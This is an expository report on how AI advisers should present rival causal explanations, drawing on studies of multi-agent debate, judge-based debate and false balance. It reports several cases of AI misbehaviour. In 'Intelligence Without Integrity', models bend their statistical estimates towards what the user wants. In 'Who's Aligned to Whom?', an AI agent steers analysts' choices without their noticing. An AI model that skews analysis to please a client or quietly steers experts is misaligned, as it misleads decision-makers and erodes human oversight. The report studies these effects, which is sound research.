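In one round, the agents' weights typically move by about 0.07 in either direction. The agents learn nothing about inflation, only which answers the others happened to give. Since they all read the same five answers, they move together, and their larger counts make them harder to move in the next round. A bank that took its model weights from the end of such a debate would get weights that had shifted by chance and that the agents held more firmly than before.

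Voting magnifies small leads. Each agent has a 0.5 probability of answering "excess demand", which makes it the most common answer among five agents about 61% of the time, if ties are split evenly. Among 101 agents, it would win about 99% of the time. This helps when the agents' favourite answer is right, as it usually is on the tests that researchers use. Here the favourite is wrong, so adding voters makes the mistake almost certain. A bank that needs a weight for every explanation also gains little from a vote that only picks one.

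The theory leaves out the content of the arguments. An agent that notices a flaw in another's reasoning should be able to do better than by counting answers. But in the experiments, the agents' average accuracy barely changed from round to round, so arguments seem to have led these small models away from right answers about as often as towards them. When Choi and colleagues made agents keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority, Qwen's average rose to about 76%, still slightly below the plain vote.

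### Different starting points and useful confidence

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, changed the debate procedure in two ways. They drew ten first answers instead of five and started the debate with the five that differed most. This raised the chance that at least one agent began with the right answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen, and from 74% to 90% for Llama. They also used reinforcement learning to train the agents to attach a calibrated confidence to each answer and to use the confidence other agents stated.

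They proved that the expected belief in the right answer rises if agents give more weight to confident answers and confident answers are more often right. In the bank's example, suppose agents that correctly name the supply shock are more confident, so each of their answers adds 0.8 to the count and any other answer adds 0.4. The expected share of the supply shock then rises from 0.30 to 0.33 in one round. If the wrong agents are more confident and the weights are swapped, the share falls to 0.27.

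The table shows accuracy averaged over the eight columns of results that Zhu and colleagues report. Two of these columns cover parts of a larger exam that also has its own column.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the first answers | 72.6% | 68.1% |
| Ordinary debate | 69.1% | 66.5% |
| Debate from varied answers | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| Debate with trained confidence | 74.2% | 70.3% |
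| Both changes | 75.1% | 70.6% |

With both changes, debate beat the vote by about 2.5 points. Some of that gain came from training the agents to choose among answers. Agents with this training that started from varied answers but didn't use confidence averaged 73.1% and 69.3%. The vote also used only five answers, while debate with varied starting answers drew on ten.

The proof requires confidence to be higher when the answer is right, a condition that is hard for a policy adviser to meet. Most models tested on the economists' statements in *Silicon Experts* stayed confident on the topics where they were least accurate.

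The largest gains from debate appear in logic puzzles. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) used puzzles in which every character is a knight who tells the truth, a knave who lies or a spy who may do either. Teams of three agents discussed the characters one at a time to work out who was who. Debate raised the share of puzzles the teams solved from 17% to 69% with four characters, from 6% to 47% with six, and from 3% to 36% with eight.

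These figures flatter debate a little, because voting was a poor way to use the teams' first answers. Before the debate, the average agent solved 35% of the four-character puzzles alone, twice as many as the vote did, presumably because weaker agents outvoted a strong one. But the average agent also improved, to 77%, so the agents did more than average out their errors. (They also had more time to reason, which may have helped without any debate.)

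The results depended mostly on how good the agents were initially. Disagreement at the start also helped, but neither a second pass through the puzzle nor showing the agents one another's confidence had a significant effect. Zhu and colleagues had to train agents before confidence became useful, which may explain why their result differed.

Even in these puzzles, agents tended to stay with the majority. Agents that began a round in a wrong majority ended it with the right answer 34% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30% with GPT-5 mini. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a weaker model, the rate in one team was only 3.6%. Agents that began in a correct majority stayed right more than 97% of the time.

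In a logic puzzle, an agent can check whether one claim contradicts another. But two accounts of inflation can both be consistent with all the facts, so an agent with the better explanation can't prove its case by pointing to a contradiction.

### Questions that leave room for interpretation

Debate tends to do worse as questions become more ambiguous. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, had pairs of small and medium-sized models exchange reasoning once. On college-level exam questions, this raised scores by 4.4 points compared with the better model working alone. On four other tasks, such as deciding whether a text supports a position or counts as hate speech, it lowered them by 3 to 8 points. (The scores are F1, a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses.)

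*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) used 50 survey questions on political and social issues, which have no right answer. The agents were much newer: GPT-5.6 models, Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling. They debated in twos and threes, with instructions to be friendly, neutral or hostile in each reply.

The tone greatly affected what the agents wrote but had little effect on their positions. They reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of friendly replies and in 10% to 19% of hostile ones, but in every setting they ended with the option they had first chosen in at least 92% of cases. When Qian secretly instructed some agents to oppose the other side's central conclusion, their opponents switched options 7.7% of the time, compared with 6.4% in normal debates.

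Keeping a position isn't a mistake when no answer is right, and Qian didn't measure whether debate improved the agents' reasoning. Debate did seem to have some effect, since Qwen usually went from completely to mostly agreeing with its own earlier statement after an objection. But a bank that reads a lively exchange about excess demand could easily conclude that the explanation had passed a hard test, when the agents would probably have kept it whatever the objections were.

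Qian suspects that the agents rarely changed their views because they all had the same prompt and similar knowledge, and recommends giving them different information. The study doesn't test this, but it could help where averaging doesn't. Agents with separate evidence for a supply shock should become more confident of it once they share that evidence, whereas an average of their forecasts doesn't show the evidence behind each one.

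A single agent that read all the evidence could reach the same conclusion. Dividing the evidence among agents therefore makes sense mainly when one agent can't read it all carefully, or when the agents use different tools to find it.

### Growing surer by arguing

A bank also needs to know how debate affects the agents' confidence. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) ran 60 debates on policy motions between ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. After each of three speeches, the models privately estimated their probability of winning. Since only one side can win, the two sides' estimates should add up to 100%.

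The debaters' average stated chance of winning was 72.9% after the opening speech, before either model had seen the other's case. It rose to 77.7% after the rebuttals and 83.3% after the closing speeches. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended at 75% or more. If both debaters put their chance at 83%, their average Brier score is 0.36 whoever wins, which is much worse than the 0.25 they would get at 50%.

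Differences in ability can't explain this, because confidence also rose, from 64.1% to 75.2%, when models debated copies of themselves. When Prasad and Nguyen told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, the models' confidence started at 50% but finished at 57.1%. College debaters in an earlier study were about as overconfident at the start, averaging 65%, although their confidence varied much more.

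An agent's confidence that it will win a debate isn't the same as its confidence that its side is true. Still, the experiment suggests that a bank shouldn't let the debating agents set the weights on rival causal models, because an agent that has spent three speeches defending the supply-shock explanation is likely to overrate its case.

These models are now out of date. Qian's figures for newer ones measure the probability of the next answer instead of a stated chance of winning, but they show a related effect. Qwen3.8-27B gave the option it went on to choose a probability of 46% from the question alone, and 93% once its own answer was part of the conversation. For Inkling, the probability rose from 78% to 99%. Objections during the debate then changed these probabilities by only a few points on average. Most of the certainty came from having stated an answer, so a bank should ask an agent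 for probabilities before asking it to commit to an explanation.

Combining the agents' confidence after a debate can create more false certainty. If two agents each give an answer a probability of 80% on independent evidence, the combined probability is

0.8 × 0.8 / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.94

But agents that have read each other's arguments share much of their evidence. Elahi and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the combined log-odds by a discount, choosing the value that worked best on separate test cases. The chosen discount was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65, which would turn the 94% into 86%. A discount of 0.5 would return the original 80%, as if the second agent had only repeated the first. The correction left nearly all the final answers the same and made the confidence in them better calibrated.

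### Two sides before a judge

Debate before a judge began as a 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues for supervising AI systems that know more than the people checking them, as Carro, Mester and colleagues recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Irving's group hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie, so that even a judge who couldn't find the answer could tell which side had it.

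The best-known experiments date from 2024. Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a text that only the debaters could read. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports that human judges in that study answered up to 88% of questions correctly. Making the debaters more persuasive also made judges more accurate. Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks, with weaker models judging stronger ones. Judges did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a hidden text, but results were mixed when they didn't. Longer debates didn't help significantly.

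If debaters can read a text that the judge can't, they can quote facts the judge doesn't have. Central bankers can usually see the same statistics as their AI advisers, so Kenton and colleagues' mixed results are probably more relevant to them.

Rahman and colleagues moved to claims that people really dispute. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims such as one about how well homemade masks block the virus. The judges first said whether a claim was true and how sure they were. They then either questioned two GPT-4o debaters over three rounds or talked to a single GPT-4o adviser that argued for a randomly chosen side.

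| | Right before | Right after | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two debaters | 63.2% | 70.1% | 0.231 |
| One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% | 0.335 |

Debate helped both groups by about seven points. It was also less likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one. Among people with mainstream views, this happened in 9% of debates, compared with 23% of sessions with a single adviser. But the judges remained overconfident after a debate. If they had all stated 70% confidence every time, their Brier score would have been 0.21.

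The single adviser was wrong about half the time by design, which makes it a weak rival. When it argued for the truth, judges ended up right in 84% of sessions, and when it argued for a falsehood, in 37%. If people responded in the same way to a better adviser, one that was right a share a of the time would bring them to an accuracy of

0.84a + 0.37(1 − a)

When a is above about 0.7, this exceeds the 70% that judges reached after a debate. Debate is therefore most useful when the bank has no good reason to trust its adviser. If the adviser is usually right, giving the wrong side an equally skilled advocate may do more harm than good.

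Carro and colleagues repeated the comparison on little-known scientific and technical subjects, with newer debaters (two copies of Claude Opus 4.5). Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it almost unchanged, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The people who read debates started ten points lower, so they had more room to improve. With roughly 90 people in one group and 80 in the other, the nine-point gap at the end could be due to chance.

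Groups of judges did better. When Carro and colleagues combined people's judgments by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Letting people discuss the debate among themselves did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

Debate helped AI judges less reliably. After reading a debate, GPT-5.2 went from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. The researchers also had panels of AI judges discuss their verdicts, after instructing some judges in each panel to start from a false belief. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer about 17% of the time and a wrong one only 9% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a right answer 11% of the time and a wrong one 28% of the time. If a bank wants AI judges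 to talk to one another, it should use different models, since copies mostly follow the majority.

### When there are more than two explanations

Every debate that these people judged had one correct side. In the bank's dispute, the evidence supports three explanations to different degrees, and a judge who only names the winner discards most of that information. If excess demand wins, as it should with a weight of 0.5, the bank is back to a forecast of 0.8 instead of 0.64. To avoid this, the judge would have to report a probability for each explanation, and the studies of contested claims tested that only for claims that were either true or false.

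Two sides also leave out the third explanation. In a debate between excess demand and the supply shock, a perfect judge would give them weights of 0.625 and 0.375, since their original weights were 5 to 3. The forecast would be

0.625 × 0.8 + 0.375 × 0.4 = 0.65

This forecast is close to 0.64, but only because the expectations model, which the debate leaves out, predicts 0.6. If the bank staged a debate between excess demand and expectations instead, the weights would be 0.71 and 0.29 and the forecast would be 0.74. The bank would then have no advocate for the supply shock when the news about energy prices arrived.

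An advisor could hold a separate debate for each pair of explanations. If the judge favours excess demand over the supply shock by 5 to 3 and over expectations by 5 to 2, the three weights must be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The supply shock should then beat expectations by 3 to 2, so the third debate checks the first two. If the judge favours the supply shock by 4 to 1 instead, at least one verdict must be wrong, perhaps because one advocate wrote better than another. The number of pairs grows quickly, from 3 with three explanations to 15 with six, and no pair includes "none of these" unless somebody argues for it.

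Debating each explanation alone, with one side for it and one against, takes fewer debates, but the side against excess demand, for example, doesn't have to defend any particular alternative. The probabilities from three separate debates could also easily add up to more than one, as they do when people judge possibilities one at a time.

The choice of question matters too. A debate on whether the bank should raise rates involves values as well as causes, so a judge who cares strongly about jobs may oppose the rise while accepting every causal claim in its favour. Asking instead whether inflation would be under 3% after a rise limits the debate to causes, and the bank can score the forecast later if it raises rates.

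The experiments with human judges apply most directly to narrower factual questions inside the dispute. For example, two models could debate whether the figures show wages rising fastest where employers are short of staff. That question has an answer, and the answer is more likely under some explanations than under others. The bank can adjust the judge's probability for overconfidence, then use Bayes' theorem to revise the weights of all three explanations, including any that neither debater mentioned.

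## When does presenting several explanations mislead?

Giving each explanation equal space, as a debate gives each side equal time, can make a weak explanation seem better supported than it is. Critics of journalism call this false balance. It can make a forecast far worse than leaving out the weaker explanation would. An adviser with several explanations available can also stress the one its client would like to hear, or list them all without recommending anything. Giving each explanation an explicit weight helps with each of these problems, though readers don't always take in the weights they see.

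### Both sides of global warming

In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) looked for false balance in four leading American newspapers. They sampled 636 news stories about global warming from 1988 to 2002, of which 340 covered whether humans were contributing to it. About 53% of those 340 stories gave roughly equal attention to the human contribution and to the view that natural fluctuations alone explained the warming. Another 35% reported both views but emphasised the human contribution. About 6% emphasised doubts about the human contribution, and 6% left those doubts out.

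The two views predict different results from cutting emissions, so they would be rival causal models if they fitted the evidence about equally well. But the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews the research, was increasingly confident that humans were contributing. Boykoff and Boykoff judged that the 35% of stories reporting both views with a clear emphasis came closest to the science. By that standard, a story can mention a weak explanation and still be accurate if it makes clear which explanation is stronger.

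The right emphasis also changes over time. The newspapers' use of balance differed significantly from the scientific position in every year from 1990 on, but not in 1988 or 1989. A story that split its attention evenly may have been fair in 1988 and misleading in 2002. A language model learns from both old and new text, so it may repeat a balance that was right when the text was written but is now misleading.

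Boykoff and Boykoff quote the journalist Ross Gelbspan, who thought opposing views should get equal weight in political and social disputes but not in scientific ones. Policy advice usually involves both kinds of dispute. If two members of the central bank's committee disagree about how much lost jobs matter, both should get a full hearing, because no data will show who is right. Their views on whether a rate rise lowers inflation should get only as much weight as the evidence supports.

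### Readers who had the numbers

Boykoff and Boykoff studied articles but not how readers interpreted them. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested what readers conclude when they read quotes from both sides and know exactly how many experts support each.

In one set of experiments, people estimated the overall score of ten films from a table that counted positive, mixed and negative reviews. Some also read a quotation from the most positive review and one from the most negative, labeled as such. The quotations made people slightly worse at telling films that critics agreed were good from films that divided them. The effect was largest in the experiment that made people rate each quotation first, so that they had to pay attention to it. In that experiment, the gap between the average estimates for the two kinds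 of film fell from 35.1 points to 30.5 on a 100-point scale.

Koehler then showed nearly 400 people how a panel of American economists, now run by the Clark Center, had voted on one of four statements. One statement was that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars; 93% of the economists agreed, 5% were uncertain and 2% disagreed. Another was that a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs; 38% agreed, 27% were uncertain and 36% disagreed. Some participants also read one comment from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed.

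For one question, people estimated how likely two randomly chosen economists were to share an opinion. According to the table, the answer is about 87% for the carbon tax and 35% for the minimum wage. Across this and two similar questions, people who read the comments saw less agreement on the statements that most economists accepted. They were also less inclined to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. The comments made little difference on the statements that divided the economists.

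Koehler offers several possible reasons. Readers may give a dissenting comment too much weight because they don't fully allow for its having been picked to show dissent. Two opposing comments may also make readers think of two camps and judge opinion to be closer to evenly split, or the conflict may leave them unsure. He suggests testing whether it helps to show comments in proportion to how many experts hold each view. With weights of 0.95 and 0.05, that would mean nineteen comments for one explanation and one for the other.

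An AI adviser's answer can easily resemble Koehler's experiment if it lists the weights and then gives each explanation a paragraph of equal length. The weights are still worth including. Northwestern University describes research in which stating the expert consensus led readers to give less weight to people who deny climate change. But Koehler's readers saw exact figures and still overestimated the disagreement, so an adviser should also give weak explanations less space.

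### The cost of equal weights

Suppose model A deserves a weight of 0.95 and predicts that a policy will work with probability 0.9, while model B deserves 0.05 and predicts 0.1. The right answer is

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86

An adviser who ignores B says 0.9, which is 0.04 too high and adds 0.04² = 0.0016 to the expected Brier score. An adviser who gives the two models equal weight says 0.5, which is 0.36 too low and adds 0.1296, or 81 times as much.

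Equal weighting isn't always the worse choice. If the leading model deserves a weight of w and the two predictions differ by D, using only the leader misses the right answer by (1 − w)D, while equal weighting misses it by (w − 0.5)D. Equal weighting is therefore better when

w − 0.5 < 1 − w

which means when w is less than 0.75. The difference D cancels out, so the threshold is the same however far apart the predictions are. The table shows the added Brier score when they differ by 0.8, as they do here.

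| Weight the leader deserves | Using only the leader | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.1024 | 0.0064 |
| 0.75 | 0.0400 | 0.0400 |
| 0.90 | 0.0064 | 0.1024 |
| 0.95 | 0.0016 | 0.1296 |

Giving the central bank's three explanations of inflation equal weights produces a forecast of 0.60 instead of 0.64, which adds only 0.0016 to the expected squared error. Relying on excess demand alone adds 0.0256. Equal weights do little harm in this case because no explanation is much better supported than the others.

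Longer lists make equal weighting riskier. If all the leading model's rivals make the same prediction, equal weights on n models give the leader only 1/n, and the threshold falls to (1 + 1/n)/2, which is 0.67 for three models and 0.55 for ten. A reader who weights ten explanations equally would therefore do better with the leading one alone once its correct weight exceeds 0.55.

Few readers will give a weak explanation equal weight, but giving it slightly too much can be enough to do harm. Suppose model B deserves a weight of q, the reader gives it u, and its forecast differs from the rival model's by D. Leaving B out makes the reader's forecast wrong by qD, and including it makes the forecast wrong by |u − q|D. So mentioning B improves the forecast only if the reader gives it less than twice the weight it deserves.

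If an explanation should get a probability of 0.05, the limit is 0.10. Readers who drift towards an even split, as Koehler's readers may have done, reach that limit only a ninth of the way from 0.05 to 0.5. If the explanation should get 0.3, an even split is still within the limit.

### Which explanations to leave out

An advisor could avoid most false balance by leaving out any explanation whose weight falls below some threshold, but an unlikely explanation can still matter a great deal if it predicts a disaster.

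Suppose the leading model gives a 0.01 chance that a policy will cause a banking crisis, and a rival with a weight of 0.05 gives a 0.9 chance. The weighted probability is

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.0545

This 5.45% probability of a crisis is more than five times the leading model's 1%. Yet leaving the rival out adds only about 0.002 to the expected Brier score, hardly more than leaving out model B did. The Brier score measures the error in the probability, not the cost of the crisis. If a government expects a crisis to cost 100 times what the policy gains, its average loss equals the gain at a probability of 1% and is 5.45 times the gain at 5.45%.

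A better threshold depends on the decision. The adviser can work out its recommendation with and without the weak explanation, and describe that explanation only if the recommendation changes. Lowering a probability of success from 90% to 86% will rarely change what a client should do, but raising the probability of a crisis from 1% to 5% often will.

The adviser should still count the explanations it leaves out. Ten explanations weighted 0.03 each add up to 0.3, as much as the bank's supply shock, so dropping them one by one could badly distort the forecast. The adviser can combine them in the line for "none of these" and name them if the client asks. A client who knows something the adviser doesn't can then object that one of them deserves more weight.

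### More explanations, more ways to please

*Intelligence Without Integrity*, the study in which the most accurate models were often the easiest to sway, raises a different objection to considering many possibilities. Its researchers simulated five years of prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which went through a merger, so they knew the merger's true effect. The merger gradually raised prices by 7% to 10% in cardiology, maternity and emergency care, and had no effect in three other departments. By the end, the average increase across all six was 4.17%. A sound analysis that averaged over the whole period after the merger would find about 2%, because it would include the months before the increases had built up.

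Fourteen models analysed the data with one of three prompts. In the neutral prompt, the user wanted to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. In the others, the user wrote "I want to show that hospitals raise prices" or "I want to show that hospitals did not raise prices". The data and the question were the same each time, so the user's wish should have had no effect on the estimate.

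Asking the strongest models to show a price rise tended to increase their estimates, and asking them to show that there was none tended to pull the estimates towards zero. The fall was especially large for the newest models from the four developers, such as Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The pattern was much the same when the researchers relabelled the hospitals as shops and the prices as revenue.

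The study plots the shifts without listing their values, and measures each one as the share of the neutral estimate that disappears under pressure. A model whose estimate fell from 2% to 0.5%, for example, would have lost 75% of the effect. This measure makes the comparison between strong and weak models less certain than it looks. If a model finds no effect with the neutral prompt, pressure can't shrink its estimate, so a poor analyst can look steady. And in the three departments where prices didn't change, an accurate model's estimate is close to zero, so even a small fall, from 0.2% to −0.2%, counts as a shift of 200%. These flaws don't explain why the strongest models' overall estimates moved, or why the general quality of their analyses fell the most under pressure.

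*Intelligence Without Integrity* suggests that being able to see more ways of analysing the data makes a model easier to sway. An analyst who knows five methods instead of one can settle on whichever gives the welcome answer, even without any dishonest intent. The study also considers the opposite possibility, that a better analyst should be better at recognising and ignoring an irrelevant hint.

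One detail supports the first view. Allowing for the gradual build-up of the price increases makes the rise look larger, and the answers that did so came disproportionately from leading models that the researchers had asked to show a rise. But there were very few such answers, the researchers didn't vary how many methods a model considered, and the choice was between statistical methods, not causal models.

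The same thing could happen with the bank's weights. Suppose the governor hints that he or she doesn't want a rate rise. If the adviser moves 0.2 of the weight from excess demand to the supply shock, its forecast falls from 0.64 to 0.56. If the governor wants the rise, moving 0.2 the other way raises the forecast to 0.72. The adviser could argue convincingly for either set of weights without saying anything false about the economy.

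But an adviser that reports only one explanation can even more easily tell people what they want to hear. It can give one governor a figure of 0.8 and another 0.4, and neither will see the explanations it left out. This depends on having alternatives to choose from, and any capable model has them whether or not it mentions them. If the adviser reports the weight it gives each explanation, the bank can at least check those weights.

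*Intelligence Without Integrity* recommends asking the same question in neutral, supportive and sceptical forms. If the bank gets 0.64, 0.72 and 0.56, the wording alone has changed the forecast by 16 percentage points, nearly twice as much as the news about energy prices did. The study also recommends asking what the evidence supports rather than how it supports a particular hypothesis, and suggests that developers could train models to keep their conclusions stable.

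### Uncertain advice and no advice

A client can also receive a fair account of every explanation and still not know what to do. If an adviser says a rate rise might work, depending on the cause of inflation, nobody can score that advice because it can't turn out to be wrong. But an adviser can make a definite recommendation even when its forecast is uncertain.

Earlier, the chance of inflation under 3% was 0.64 with a rate rise and 0.44 without one. The table splits both figures by explanation. One committee member counts inflation of 3% or more as a loss of 10 and the jobs and output lost to higher rates as a loss of 1. The last column shows that member's expected gain from the rise.

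| Causal model | Weight | With a rise | Without a rise | Gain from the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess demand | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 2.4 |
| Supply shock | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −1.0 |
| Expectations | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Weighted average | | 0.64 | 0.44 | 1.0 |

A good adviser would recommend the rise to this member and say what would change the recommendation, rather than evasively reporting only that two explanations favour the rise and one doesn't. If the other two explanations keep the same proportions to each other, the rise would do this member more harm than good only if the supply shock had a weight above 0.65.

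The adviser can also say how strong the evidence would have to be, so that the bank knows which figures to watch and how much they matter. Raising the weight of the supply shock from 0.3 to 0.65 takes findings that are about 4.3 times as likely under it as under the other two explanations combined. The news that energy accounted for nearly all the price rises, while service prices stood still, was only about 2.6 times as likely. It raised the weight to 0.53 and cut the expected gain from 1.0 to about 0.26, so the recommendation stood. A second, independent finding of the same strength would reverse it.

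The committee member who counts the lost jobs and output as a loss of 3 needs different advice. For that member, the rise has an expected loss of 1.0 and would do more harm than good even if the evidence ruled out the supply shock. The adviser can give both members a clear recommendation without deciding whose values are right.

Sometimes a recommendation is too close to call, and the adviser should say so. But models may more often hedge too little than too much. In Okumura's business cases, they recommended actions without mentioning a rival explanation, and on the economists' statements, they answered "uncertain" about half as often as the economists did. The models had to pick an answer or help a client present one, so the results don't show what the models would do if they were free to avoid the question.

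### What developers want from their models

Developers have written rules that bear on both false balance and evasion. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one value, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. Another, supporting human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

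A model that presents an explanation with a weight of 0.05 as an even bet misstates its uncertainty, so honesty is a reason to avoid false balance. Listing possibilities without indicating what follows from them does little to help anyone choose.

But OpenAI doesn't want models to make the choice themselves. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a warning that a model undermines people's agency if it "privately decides" what they really want. The model may point out consequences they have overlooked and help them reflect. The bank's adviser would meet this standard by showing each committee member what follows from that member's own values. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have such obvious answers that they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Deciding how much weight a minority view in economics deserves is often difficult.

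In the "Seek the truth together" section of its February 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to avoid steering users with an agenda and to be objective by default. According to McKay, in *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, that version also treated refusing to discuss a topic as a kind of agenda.

In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information where informed people disagree because they have different values or because the evidence is unclear. Where the evidence is clear, Anthropic wants Claude to state it plainly, even if some people won't like the answer.

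Many policy questions are neither settled nor evenly contested. If the leading explanation deserves a weight of 0.8, calling the question settled hides a real chance that the explanation is wrong, but readers who are told it is contested may give the rival explanations equal weight. An advisor can state the weight instead of choosing either label.

Tests of political even-handedness can push models to present several sides of settled questions. OpenAI published one such test in October 2025. The news article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* reports that the test checks whether a model expresses political opinions, amplifies a user's emotional language or covers a contested topic from one side. The article criticizes OpenAI for never defining bias. Without a definition, it is hard to tell whether one-sided coverage is biased or reflects the evidence.

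*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) defines neutrality as "maximum equal approval". On a controversial topic, as many people as possible from each side should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage should be the same on both sides. Stray argues that accuracy isn't enough, because a model can deceive people using only true facts.

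Approval may still conflict with calibration. Suppose the proper weights for models A and B are 0.95 and 0.05. Suppose also that 90% of A's supporters and 20% of B's approve of an answer that uses those weights, while 60% of each group approve of one that weights the models equally. Stray's rule favours the second answer, which worsens the expected Brier score by 0.1296. The conflict would disappear if B's supporters approved of an answer that stated their argument fairly but gave it a low weight. Stray's rule is better suited to disputes about values, which have no correct weights to distort.

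Koehler's economic statements could be used to test a model for false balance. If the model wrote equally two-sided answers about the carbon tax and the minimum wage, it would hide that economists largely agreed about one and were divided about the other. A tester could ask the model how the panel voted on each statement, then ask the same question of people who had read only the model's answer. If the model reports the votes correctly but its readers get them wrong, the problem is how it presents the explanations.

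## What do decision-makers do with advice that offers several explanations?

Experiments suggest that people who see several rival causal models often don't average them. Many focus on the worst case, and others follow the model that predicts the best outcome. When an AI adviser gives only one answer, professional analysts usually adopt the option it argues for, and people who can get such an answer almost stop saying that they don't know. No trial appears to have compared AI advice based on one causal model with AI advice based on several.

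### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

The most relevant trial comes from Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, which the AI company Anthropic published in October 2026. The researchers asked 50 specialists in causal inference (the statistics of working out what causes what) to evaluate a farm advice programme with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code.

The programme belonged to a fictional farming cooperative, and about 40% of members had chosen to join it. The cooperative's board would extend the programme if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4%, but hadn't defined productivity. To estimate the gain, each analyst had to make four decisions with two defensible options each.

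| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield relative to operating costs |
| Method of comparison | Adjust for measured differences between farms | Compare changes over time |
| Farms covered | Those in the programme | The full membership |
| Weighting | Every farm equally | By production |

Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, so the analyst's choices could decide whether the programme passed.

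For each decision, a coin flip secretly determined which option the agent would favour. A fifth flip determined whether it leaned towards extending the programme or ending it. The agent had to argue honestly, leave the data unaltered and change its view if the data clearly contradicted it.

Across four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), none of research experience, education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence.

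Only the choice of method is clearly a choice between causal models. Adjusting for measured differences assumes that nothing unmeasured, such as the farmers' skill, explains why farms in the programme did better. Comparing changes over time allows for a constant difference in skill, but assumes that both groups' yields would have changed by the same amount without the programme. The other three decisions are about what to measure and whose results should count, and these depend partly on what the board values.

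The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller and less certain. Analysts were 17 points more likely to recommend an option when the agent favoured it, but chance alone would produce an effect at least that large about 7% of the time (p = 0.069). The agent may have had more influence through the earlier decisions. In an analysis that Herdağdelen and colleagues hadn't planned, the agent's four analytical leanings correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

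Suppose the programme raises yield per hectare by 5% but yield relative to costs by only 2%. An agent that persuades the analyst to use the first measure has largely settled the recommendation before anyone discusses it. A central bank's adviser could have the same effect by choosing which measure of inflation to explain.

The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. But 77% repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along with the agent. Either way, a coin flip contains no information about farming, so a board that read the analysts' reports would mistake a random choice for an expert's judgment.

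KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that in 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. Analysts who followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendations as everyone else.

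The trial used one task with invented data, and the analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. More importantly, they had instructed the agent to take sides, whereas an ordinary adviser has no such instruction. But even with no assigned preference, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If a bank, a ministry and a university all use the same model, its usual preferences may lead them to the same conclusion, which they may mistake for independent confirmation.

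### Would the analysts have done better alone?

Eleven other analysts did the task without AI. About six of the 11 (55%) produced analyses with severe flaws in method or code, compared with about three of the 50 (6%) who used the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 minutes with it.

According to 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), the 11 chose to work without AI rather than being randomly assigned, so they may have differed from the others in skill or effort. Even so, a bank that banned AI agents to protect its economists' independence might get more independent judgments and more coding errors.

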